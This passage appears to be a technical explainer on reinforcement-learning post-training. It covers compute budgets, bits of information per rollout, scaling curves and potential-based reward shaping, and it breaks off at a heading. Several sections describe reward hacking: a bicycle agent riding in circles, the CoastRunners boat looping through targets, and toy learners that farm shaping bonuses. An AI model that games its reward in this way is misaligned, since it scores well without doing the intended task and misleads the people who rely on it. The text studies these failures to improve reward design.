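Generation takes most of the time in a reinforcement-learning run, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the arithmetic operations if the algorithm uses each token once. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter to generate a token and about six to learn from it. Generation is slow because the model produces tokens one at a time, and the processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each one. An update can process all the tokens of an answer at once.

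Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, count operations in this way and split the total into three parts:

C_total = C_search + C_learning + C_reward

The computing budget of a reinforcement-learning run covers generating rollouts, updating the policy, and running any model that scores the answers. One study trained small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with roughly fixed budgets, and varied how each budget was divided. For a 3-billion-parameter model with rewards from simple rules, the best training reward came when updates took about 72 per cent of the operations. When a second model, with 7 billion parameters, scored the reasoning, the best share for updates fell to about 44 per cent, largely because the scoring model used part of the budget.

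The more expensive reward made little difference to the results. The best model trained with it answered 71.4 per cent of 500 test questions correctly, against 70.8 per cent for the best model trained only on whether the final answer was right, a difference of three questions. Wilhelm and Kao used few seeds and trained only a small set of added weights, so their percentages may not carry over to larger runs. But the breakdown of costs can clearly differ greatly between two runs with the same total.

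### How much information a rollout provides

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with pretraining and argues that reinforcement learning is expensive because each rollout gives the model so little to learn from.

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a text and then receives the correct one. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. But much of any text is predictable, so Ord estimates that a model gets only about 3 new bits per token for most of its training. As a rough check, he divides the storage capacity of GPT-4's weights, which he puts at 3 × 10¹³ bits, by about 10¹³ training tokens, and again gets 3.

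In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most one bit per rollout, however long the rollout is. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. With rollouts of 10,000 tokens, the model receives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For programming tasks that take a person more than an hour, Ord guesses that a rollout needs about a million tokens, which reduces the maximum to 0.000001 bits. Compared with 3 bits per token, these figures are lower by factors of 30,000 and 3 million. (Ord's own summary gives a more cautious range of 1,000 to 1,000,000.)

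A rollout provides the full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. For a pass rate p, the average information is the *entropy* of the outcome:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Pass rate | Bits per rollout | Tokens generated per bit, at 10,000 tokens a rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 21,000 |
| 2% | 0.14 | 71,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 880,000 |

At a pass rate of 2 per cent, a success provides 5.6 bits because it is unexpected. But 98 per cent of the rollouts fail, and each failure provides only 0.03 bits. The formula is symmetrical, so a model that succeeds 99 per cent of the time gets just 0.08 bits per rollout on average. Ord points out that this could make it expensive to train a model to be highly reliable.

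Each failed rollout on the clicking combination lock reveals at least one bit of the 50-bit code, while a failed rollout on the silent lock reveals almost nothing.

Ord raises several objections to his own argument. The figures are upper limits, and a model may not absorb all the information it receives in either kind of training. Some bits are also more useful than others, since it nearly always helps to know whether a solution works but rarely helps to know the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Finally, a reward can give partial credit. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits of information, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones.

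The second objection seems the most serious, because a pretrained model has already learned a lot. If it sometimes uses the right strategy, training only has to make that strategy more frequent, and picking one strategy out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits. We therefore can't work out how many bits training needs just by counting how many it provides.

Developers can also get more information out of each rollout. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, in which a single failed command among hundreds of successful ones hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available commands, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for the next tokens. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint.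 This gives the model a target for each token in that passage, much as pretraining does, but someone has to identify the mistake and write a useful hint.

Ord suspects that the lack of information mainly limits how broad a model's abilities become. DeepMind's Atari program became excellent at single games, but learning one game usually made it worse at learning another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects no one specifically chose, whereas reinforcement learning covers the tasks developers select. On this view, reinforcement learning can produce great skill in mathematics and programming but will bring fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. This hypothesis about how skills transfer could be wrong even if every number above is right.

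### Predicting the result of a longer run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which studies how to predict what a long run will achieve before a developer pays for it. At the same $3 per hour, that would be more than $1.2 million, though they used a newer and probably more expensive type of processor.

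Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 48 problems per step, and every 100 steps the researchers measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They found that the pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve as the compute C increases:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to the value for the paper's best method, the model makes half the gain by C_mid, 80 per cent by twice that compute and 94 per cent by four times. After that, more compute adds little unless the developer changes something else.

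For the main test, Khatri and colleagues ran this method, which they call ScaleRL, for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000, and it closely predicted the rest. They did the same with a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, fitting the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicting up to 45,000. Scout reached a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

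These predictions are useful, but the developer must first pay for a third to a half of the run. The earliest part does not help, since the researchers usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit. The curve describes performance on new problems from the same collection as the training problems, and in runs with small batches this kept improving after performance on outside tests had stalled.

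The curves are perhaps most useful for comparing methods, because a method that leads early may not lead later. Small batches looked better at first, but larger ones reached a higher ceiling. A limit of about 14,000 tokens per answer gave faster early progress than one of 32,000, but the higher limit eventually gave better results. A team that chose its settings from short trials would have chosen wrongly in both cases. When Khatri and colleagues compared ScaleRL with methods from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and MiniMax, ScaleRL had the highest estimated ceiling, a pass rate of 61 per cent.

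ScaleRL combines existing techniques and introduces no new algorithm. The researchers tested each technique by removing it and training again for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most removals affected how quickly the model improved but had little effect on the highest performance it could reach.

How much a setting mattered also depended on the other settings. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities, and more precise arithmetic in the last layer reduces the mismatch. The added precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent in an early version of the method, but once the other improvements were in place, it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped Scout. Three identical runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings within about 2 percentage points of their average, so many of the smaller differences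 between methods could be due to chance.

### Dividing a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues started from models that were already pretrained. A developer who trains a model from scratch must also decide when to stop pretraining, and testing different stopping points with large language models would mean pretraining many of them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess instead, where much smaller models can learn something worthwhile.

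Researchers pretrained models on human games from the website Lichess, written as sequences of moves. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finished with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. Even for a model with only 50 million parameters, 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 GPU-hours.

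The researchers pretrained models of four sizes by different amounts, 36 combinations in all, and then trained each with reinforcement learning. This let them find the best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning for any total budget. Small budgets were best spent almost entirely on pretraining, because weak models gained little from reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, rising from 5 to 32 per cent for the smallest model, which had 20 million parameters.

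Models that predicted human moves better after pretraining solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. Shen and colleagues fitted a formula to these patterns and used it to estimate how best to divide budgets they had not tested between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They estimated that the best share for reinforcement learning was about 20 per cent at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice, and 28 per cent where a 680-million-parameter model does.

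Applying these percentages to the largest language models would be risky, because the formula covers budgets of up to 10²¹ operations, while Ord puts the pretraining of today's leading models at around 10²⁵. Some evidence suggests that the general pattern holds outside chess. Shen and colleagues pretrained a language model with a billion parameters, mainly on mathematical text, and applied reinforcement learning to 14 versions of it from different points in pretraining. The versions with more pretraining reached higher scores and improved faster. Shen and colleagues did not work out the best division of a budget for this model.

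The best division of compute also depends on what the developer measures. The percentages above are for solving a puzzle on the first attempt. When the researchers gave each model 16 attempts and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. Much of the benefit therefore came from training the model to solve on its first attempt puzzles that it could already solve within 16.

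On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. The balance between these effects may differ in other fields. The Cursor Research Team (2026) found in *Composer 2 Technical Report* that reinforcement learning on programming tasks improved both the average result and the best of several attempts.

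### The dispute over returns

Researchers disagree about how much additional reinforcement learning improves a model. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord compares it with using more compute for *inference*, which means letting the finished model write more tokens per use. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show the score on AIME problems as compute increases about 100-fold. The score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent with more inference, but only from about 33 to 66 per cent with more reinforcement learning.

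The charts use a logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold increase in compute covers the same distance. The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep as the line for inference, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases. Ord concludes that getting from 20 to 80 per cent requires 10,000 times as much training compute, but only 100 times as much inference compute. A later chart for OpenAI's o3 is roughly consistent with this, with scores rising from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. The 10,000 figure is rounded up generously, since the percentages taken literally give a factor of about 4,300 from the first chart and 7,400 from the second.

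According to Ord, developers could afford such poor returns because they were spending very little on reinforcement learning at first. If pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total only from 101 to 110. The next tenfold increase raises it to 200, and the one after that to 1,100. Ord wrote in October 2025 that the leading developers were close to the point where the two costs are equal, and he expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase. He also estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a million times more reinforcement learning, which no one could afford.

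In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a direct reply, Epoch AI agrees that longer reasoning accounts for much of the benefit of reinforcement learning, and that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve. But it considers the data behind the factor of 10,000 too limited for strong conclusions, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts and the lines are based on only a few points. Better methods can also make the curve steeper. Epoch AI notes that ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as an older method on comparable tests, though with much less compute than o1 or o3.

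The factor is very sensitive to the slope. If the line for reinforcement learning were twice as steep, the same improvement would need half as many tenfold increases, and the factor would fall from 10,000 to 100. A modest error in reading the chart, or a year of good research progress, could therefore overturn the conclusion. On ScaleRL's S-shaped curve with B = 2, performance rises from 20 to 80 per cent of the possible gain with four times as much compute, then levels off. That gain is smaller than the rise on the AIME, so the two are not directly comparable, but the curve suggests that a steady rise over a factor of 10,000 probably reflects changes in models, tasks and methods as well as longer training.

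Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of using a model at a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months. At the fastest rate in Epoch AI's range, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, since small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them.

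This weakens the claim that long reasoning will remain a burden, at least for any fixed task. It does not contradict Ord's estimate of the return on training, because new abilities could be expensive at first and still become cheap within a few years. The argument that further reinforcement learning costs too much depends mainly on that return, and outsiders do not have the data to measure it for the leading models.

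### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

In early 2025, reinforcement learning still used little compute compared with pretraining. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1. That was 3.75 per cent of the compute used for pretraining. By July 2025, xAI had presented a chart for Grok 4 that, as Ord reads it, shows about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

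Some of the highest figures since then come from Cursor, whose coding tool is now called Grok Build. The company used 20 times as much reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 as for the previous version, according to the agency Digital Applied. Training after pretraining took more compute than pretraining the base model. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, the company's own training accounted for 85 per cent of the compute for the newer Composer 2.5, almost six times as much as went into the model it started from, Kimi K2.5 by the Chinese company Moonshot.

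The 85 per cent includes what the page calls "additional training" as well as reinforcement learning. For Composer 2, which started from the same model, that meant further pretraining on large amounts of code. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is freely available, so Cursor could put its whole budget into the later stages. A company that pretrains its own models has to make the trade-off that Shen and colleagues studied.

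Measuring cost as a share of compute also leaves out some of the equipment. A model learning to program needs somewhere to run its code, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes giving each rollout its own virtual computer, with up to hundreds of thousands in a single cluster. These ran on ordinary processors in four regions of the world, while the GPUs were in three. Repeating an interrupted rollout was expensive enough that Cursor built a system to save rollouts partway through. Cursor is working with SpaceXAI to train its next model from scratch with ten times as much total compute, so this time Cursor's own costs will include pretraining.

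## Reward shaping: speeding up learning without changing the goal

Without pretraining, a robot arm is unlikely to succeed early on, so designers usually change the reward to help it learn. A reward that matches the task metric exactly, such as 1 for a pressed button and 0 otherwise, is often too sparse to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observe that experts therefore tend to replace it with a dense reward, which they find by trial and error. *Reward shaping* means adding reward for intermediate progress in this way. It makes learning easier, but the policy that collects the most shaped reward may not be the one the designer wanted.

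### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the choice of a reward function as an optimisation problem. They start with a learning algorithm, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments, and a measure of success called *fitness*, which plays the part of the task metric. For each candidate r, the algorithm learns in a randomly chosen environment, and the fitness function F scores the resulting history h. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average score:

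r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)], where h is the history of a learner trained with r

This definition does not require r* to resemble F, and in their experiments it did not. In one, a simulated animal lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for every step it was not hungry. Eating relieved its hunger for only one step, and it could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

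Many reward functions beat the obvious one, which depends on hunger alone because thirst has no direct effect on fitness. The best one gave −0.05 when the animal was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, and positive rewards when it was not hungry. The extra penalty of 0.04 for thirst taught the animal to drink, which it had to do before it could eat. With much larger penalties for thirst, the animal spent its time avoiding thirst and did not eat often enough.

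The researchers had no formula for the fitness of a reward function, so they had to simulate a learner's whole lifetime of 75,000 steps to measure it. One lifetime for each candidate comes to 243 million steps, and they also averaged over several environments and repeated the test with different learning and exploration rates. This takes little compute on a small grid. Under the same definition of fitness, judging a single candidate on a larger task still means training a policy with it.

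Singh and colleagues score an agent's entire lifetime, including its early mistakes, so their optimal reward has to produce fast learning as well as good final behaviour. A designer who cares only about the finished policy would score that policy alone, but would still have to train it first.

### When the bonus replaces the goal

Suppose a learner stands on a line, ten steps from a goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the rollout. To speed up learning, the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for every step towards the goal and nothing for a step away from it. The discount factor is 0.99.

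Walking straight to the goal earns ten bonuses and the final reward, for a return of about 1.87. Stepping forward and back for ever earns a bonus on every second step:

0.1 + 0.1γ² + 0.1γ⁴ + … = 0.1 / (1 − γ²) ≈ 5.03

The best policy does slightly better still, with a return of about 5.41. It walks to the square beside the goal and steps back and forth there without ever reaching the goal. Raising the reward for the goal to 5 would be just enough to break the loop. But with a discount factor of 0.999, the loop is worth about 50, so a designer who changed the discount factor would also have to find a new reward for the goal.

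Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem when training an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

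A better-known case is the boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not directly for progress towards the finish. OpenAI trained a policy on the score, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The policy instead steered the boat into an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

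Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. That is a fair description of their effect, but the points were the game's own scoring system, not something OpenAI had added to speed up training. A designer who adopts a ready-made reward can inherit this kind of flaw. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy scores highly on the reward function without doing the intended task.

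Giving each bonus only once prevents loops, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which behaviour is best. If the learner on the line received 0.5 for touching a marker two steps behind its starting point, the best policy would be to go back and touch the marker before heading to the goal.

### Potential-based shaping

The bicycle needed a penalty for driving away, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how large such a penalty has to be. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state s. States that seem close to success usually get a high potential. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives the normal reward plus

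F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Shaping adds a reward equal to the discounted potential of the state the learner enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. Progress therefore increases the learner's reward, and retreating reduces it by about the same amount.

The proof that this is safe takes only a few lines. In a rollout that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the bonuses add the following to the return:

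[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. Only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). A rollout that never ends has the same total if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γᵀ then shrinks towards zero. Shaping therefore changes the return of every rollout from s₀ by the same amount, so the difference in average return between any two policies stays the same. A policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is just as close to optimal for the original.

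On the line, the potential can start at 0 and rise by 0.1 with each step, reaching 0.9 on the square beside the goal. The goal ends the rollout, so its potential is 0. The first step forward earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.099. Stepping back earns −0.1, which is discounted to −0.099 because it comes one step later, so the loop now earns nothing.

| Behaviour | Original return | With 0.1 per step forward | With potential-based shaping |
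|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the goal | 0.91 | 1.87 | 0.91 |
| Steps back and forth at the start | 0 | 5.03 | 0 |
| Steps back and forth beside the goal | 0 | 5.41 | 0 |

The last column matches the first because the potential at the start is zero. With any other starting potential, all three returns would shift by the same amount.

The guarantee holds only if the shaping formula uses the same discount factor as the training; otherwise, the terms do not cancel. The potential must also depend only on the state, as *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes, and not on the action the learner took to get there.

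The final potential must be zero even when the developer cuts a rollout off at a time limit, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the potential on the line rises by 0.2 with each step toward the goal, the limit is 20 steps, and the developer forgets to reset the potential when time runs out. A learner that waits beside the goal until the end earns 0.99²⁰ × 1.8, or about 1.47. Reaching the goal earns only 0.91, so waiting is now the best policy.

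The potential does not have to be accurate, since the terms cancel whatever numbers the designer picks. It can also change during training, as long as each step subtracts the same number that the previous step added. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving a potential function while the policy learns.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task. (The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace an earlier form of the safety result to a 1975 paper by Porteus.) Other bonuses may still be harmless in a particular task. On the combination lock that clicks after each correct action, for example, a bonus for every click is safe because the learner can't collect the same click twice in a rollout and only the correct sequence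 earns them all.

That bonus also ranks a policy that jams the lock at step 40 above one that jams it at step 2, which potential-based shaping cannot do. Policies that fail to open the lock all have an original return of zero, and potential-based shaping keeps their returns equal. It therefore doesn't help an algorithm that compares only the total returns of whole rollouts. This includes the language-model methods that compare a group of answers to the same question, since the shaped totals are still equal when every answer fails. Potential-based shaping can help only algorithms that learn from the rewards of single steps.

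### Potentials as initial predictions

Q-learning is the standard example of an algorithm that learns from single steps. Like the off-policy methods described earlier, it predicts the return from each action in each state and corrects the prediction after every step. These predictions are its *Q-values*.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners, one of which receives potential-based bonuses. The other receives only the original reward, but each of its initial predictions is higher by the state's potential. Given the same experience, the two make identical updates throughout training.

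The first step on the line shows why. The shaped learner starts with predictions of 0 everywhere and receives a bonus of 0.099, so its prediction for the starting state is 0.099 too low. The other learner receives no bonus, but its predictions start at 0 for the starting state and 0.1 for the next state. The latter is worth 0.099 after discounting, so this learner makes the same correction. Their corrections also match at every later step, so their predictions always differ by Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for all actions in a state, both learners rank the actions identically. They also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing predictions, as nearly all such methods do.

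A fixed potential is therefore a set of initial guesses about how good each state is. This helps explain why shaping doesn't change the goal, since training gradually corrects initial guesses. For a task with few states, Wiewiora recommends writing the potentials directly into the table of predictions. A neural network has no such table, and its initial predictions are hard to set state by state, so shaping is still useful there.

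The equivalence also implies that a poor potential can slow learning down. If the initial predictions are below the true values, a learner may need exponentially many steps to find the goal. In a task without randomness, predictions that start too high keep the number of steps polynomial, because untried actions look attractive. This principle of optimism may also explain part of the result with the hungry animal. Singh and colleagues suggest that the simplest hunger-based reward did badly because it could not be negative. When initial predictions are close to zero, small penalties make actions the animal has tried look worse than untried ones.

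### Choosing a potential

In theory, the best potential is the optimal value function V*, which gives the highest average return obtainable from each state. With Φ = V*, the best action in every state has an average shaped reward of zero, and every worse action has a negative one. The learner no longer has to look ahead, because the shaped reward for an action already reflects its later consequences.

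But anyone who knew the optimal value function V*, and how each action changes the state, could work out the best policy without training. On the silent combination lock, a potential that rose along the correct sequence would reduce the search from about 10¹⁵ rollouts to about fifty, but the designer would need to know the combination to write it. The first two methods in Devidze's thesis assume a teacher who already has the optimal policy and its values. Such a teacher can speed up another learner's training but can't help with a task that no one has solved.

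In practice, designers approximate V*. Klassen describes how Ng, Harada and Russell did this for a grid on which each move succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. A move towards the goal gains roughly 0.8 squares, so the number of steps remaining is about the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the negative of that number is a reasonable potential. For a second grid, where the learner had to collect numbered flags in order, they estimated the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly, scaled it down as the learner collected flags, and negated the result.

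It is much harder to estimate how far a half-written proof is from completion. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) derives the ideal potential for that task, but the true values are unavailable, so it uses the potential only as a guide to designing a good step-by-step reward. *A Subgoal-driven Framework* takes a similar approach with language models that navigate websites, and gives up the formal guarantee to get a signal the model can learn from.

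Even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used V* itself as the potential on a grid of 25 by 25 squares and varied only the initial Q-values. When these started at 1 or at −1, the learner had not found a good policy after 100,000 steps. Starting at 1, it had to try every action, possibly many times, to bring the wrong predictions down. Starting at −1, it tended to repeat whichever action it happened to try first, since almost any result was better than −1. Starting at zero worked quickly, and a value close to zero worked best. (The paper prints this value as 0.01, but its explanation requires a number slightly below zero.)

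A designer can correct such a mismatch by adding a constant to the potential of every state that does not end the rollout. Wiewiora showed that a shaped learner behaves as if its predictions started at the initial Q-value plus the potential, so subtracting the initial Q-value from the potential cancels the initial Q-value's effect. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, a discount factor of 0.95 and a potential that measured the distance perfectly. For each initial Q-value they tried, the learner found the best policy within 250,000 steps only with the matching constant. The constants differed by just 1, and none changed which policy was best.

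The correction can also cause problems. When every step gives a reward of −1, as is common in tasks where speed matters, the matching constant for that grid is −20. Ending the rollout then moves the learner from a potential of around −20 to 0, which adds about 20 to the reward wherever it happens, even if the rollout ends because time ran out. In some runs, the learner learned to return to a square where the time limit had once cut it off, and never found the goal. In others, with the same settings, it solved the task very quickly.

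The same correction helped a neural network learn Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential and trained ten runs for each of several constants. Only two constants produced policies that solved the task reliably, and the better one offset the penalty of 1 per step.

The size of the potential also affects how quickly the agent learns. On the line, the square beside the goal has a potential of 0.9, so the reward for the final step is 1 − 0.9, or 0.1. If the potential rose twice as fast, that reward would be 1 − 1.8, or −0.8. The ranking of policies would be the same, but a learner whose predictions started at zero would lower its estimate of the final step's value the first time it reached the goal, and it might take a long time to correct this.

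Very small steps are another difficulty, because the formula discounts the new potential and not the old one. An improvement of δ from a state with positive potential Φ earns a positive bonus only if

δ > Φ(1 − γ)/γ

For Φ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.009. A robot arm that moved steadily towards its target but raised its potential by only 0.005 per step would receive a small penalty at each step. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem with potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal, but this adds another hyperparameter.

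Other experiments confirm that a potential can slow or harm learning even when it leaves the goal unchanged. *RECREG* (2026), which studies learning under safety rules, tested two potential-based shaping methods in a small grid world. With one learning algorithm, the first method made training slightly unstable and led to a worse policy. With a second algorithm, it made the policy collapse into the safest behaviour, which earned no reward. The other method improved the results of both algorithms.

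### How much exploration good shaping can save

Proofs that shaping is safe are much more common than proofs that it helps. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews the theory and finds only partial explanations of why shaping helps. One, by Laud and DeJong in 2003, uses the *reward horizon*, the number of decisions between an action and a reward that gives useful information about that action. If the horizon is short, the learning time is polynomial in the size of a critical region, which may be much smaller than the whole task.

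Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, give a more detailed result for tasks with few enough states to list. They assume that the designer can supply an estimate Ṽ of each state's optimal value, and that the true value is never more than β times the estimate. If β = 1.5, a state with an estimate of 10 has an optimal value of at most 15.

Their algorithm starts from an optimistic method like those described earlier. It makes the exploration bonuses proportional to the estimate Ṽ, so the learner explores states with low estimates less. It also caps the predicted value of each state at βṼ. Without the cap, the algorithm could predict a value as high as the maximum return for an unexplored state, and the learner would have to visit that state to correct the prediction.

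The cap lets the learner skip whole regions. If an action's immediate reward plus the cap of the next state is below what the best policy earns, the learner stops choosing that action after a limited number of tries. It never has to explore states that it can reach only through such actions. In a maze with the start in the middle and the goal on the right, a learner with a good estimate tests the entrances to the left half and ignores the rest of that half.

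To measure the saving, Gupta and colleagues bound the *regret*, which is the total amount by which the learner's returns fall short of the best policy's over T rollouts. Leaving out logarithms, the main term is

HβṼ_max √(S_remain · A · T)

where H and A are the numbers of steps and actions, as before, Ṽ_max is the largest estimate, and S_remain is the number of states that the estimate fails to rule out. The average shortfall per rollout is this figure divided by T, so the number of rollouts needed to bring it down to a given level is proportional to S_remain. Ruling out half the maze halves that number, and ruling out 99 per cent of the states divides it by a hundred.

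Testing the entrances also takes samples. If the estimate rules out an action by a margin of Δ, the learner may have to try it about (βṼ_max/Δ)² times before giving it up. A less accurate estimate needs a larger β, which raises the caps, shrinks the margins and leaves more of the task to explore.

Simulations in three small mazes mostly matched the theory. Shaping helped most in a double corridor, where half the states were irrelevant, and much less in a single corridor, where every route led the same way. The caps generally helped more than the scaled bonuses. Moderate errors in the estimate made little difference, but large ones slowed learning noticeably where only a few paths led to the goal. The algorithm could also find a suitable β during training, although this worked less well as the errors grew.

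These results show that approximate knowledge can greatly reduce exploration, but the simulations started from good estimates, which Gupta and colleagues produced by computing the true optimal values and multiplying them by random factors. The algorithm also uses the estimate inside its exploration method, rather than adding a bonus to the reward and running PPO. The theorem therefore does not give the number of rollouts that a typical dense reward saves.

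*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a similar estimate to reduce how far ahead the learner must plan. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the benefits of structured prior knowledge as a shorter effective horizon or a smaller set of states to search.

According to Gupta and colleagues, practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping in its unbiased form, and for most applications they write heuristic rewards that may change which policy is best. They then have to check whether the trained policy still does the task.

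## Why tuning a reward takes many full training runs

A heuristic reward is usually a weighted sum, so its designer has to choose a weight for each term and train a new policy to test each set of weights.

### A reward with fourteen weights

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CARO*, trained a four-legged robot to walk at a commanded speed and turning rate. Their reward has 14 terms, including these seven:

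| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | Closeness to the commanded speed, from 0 to 1 | 1.0 |
| Turning rate | Closeness to the commanded rate, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Foot air time | Seconds a foot spent in the air, minus 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Vertical movement | Squared vertical speed of the body | −2.0 |
| Joint limits | How far the joints go past their limits | −10 |
| Motor torque | Sum of squared torques | −0.00001 |
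| Joint acceleration | Sum of squared accelerations | −0.00000025 |

The other seven terms penalise tilting, rocking, a body height other than 36 centimetres, abrupt changes in the policy's commands, collisions, slipping feet and unusual joint positions.

A weight is a poor guide to a term's influence, because the terms have different units. If each of the robot's 12 joints accelerates at 200 radians per second squared, the squares add up to 480,000 and the penalty is 0.12 points. A joint that goes 0.012 radians (less than one degree) past its limit is also penalized 0.12 points, although the weight on that term is 40 million times as large. To choose sensible weights, a designer has to know how large each term becomes once the robot moves.

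Suitable weights for a reward's terms depend on the robot. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) lists the weights for seven walking robots. The torque weight for the small Unitree A1 is 20 times the one for ANYmal, a much heavier robot whose motors produce larger torques. Eight of the nine weights for ANYmal are the same as those Yang and colleagues used on a different robot, which suggests that designers often start with numbers that worked elsewhere. Rewards with many terms remain common. For example, the walking reward in *Shape Your Body* (2026) has 23.

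### Why one weight at a time is not enough

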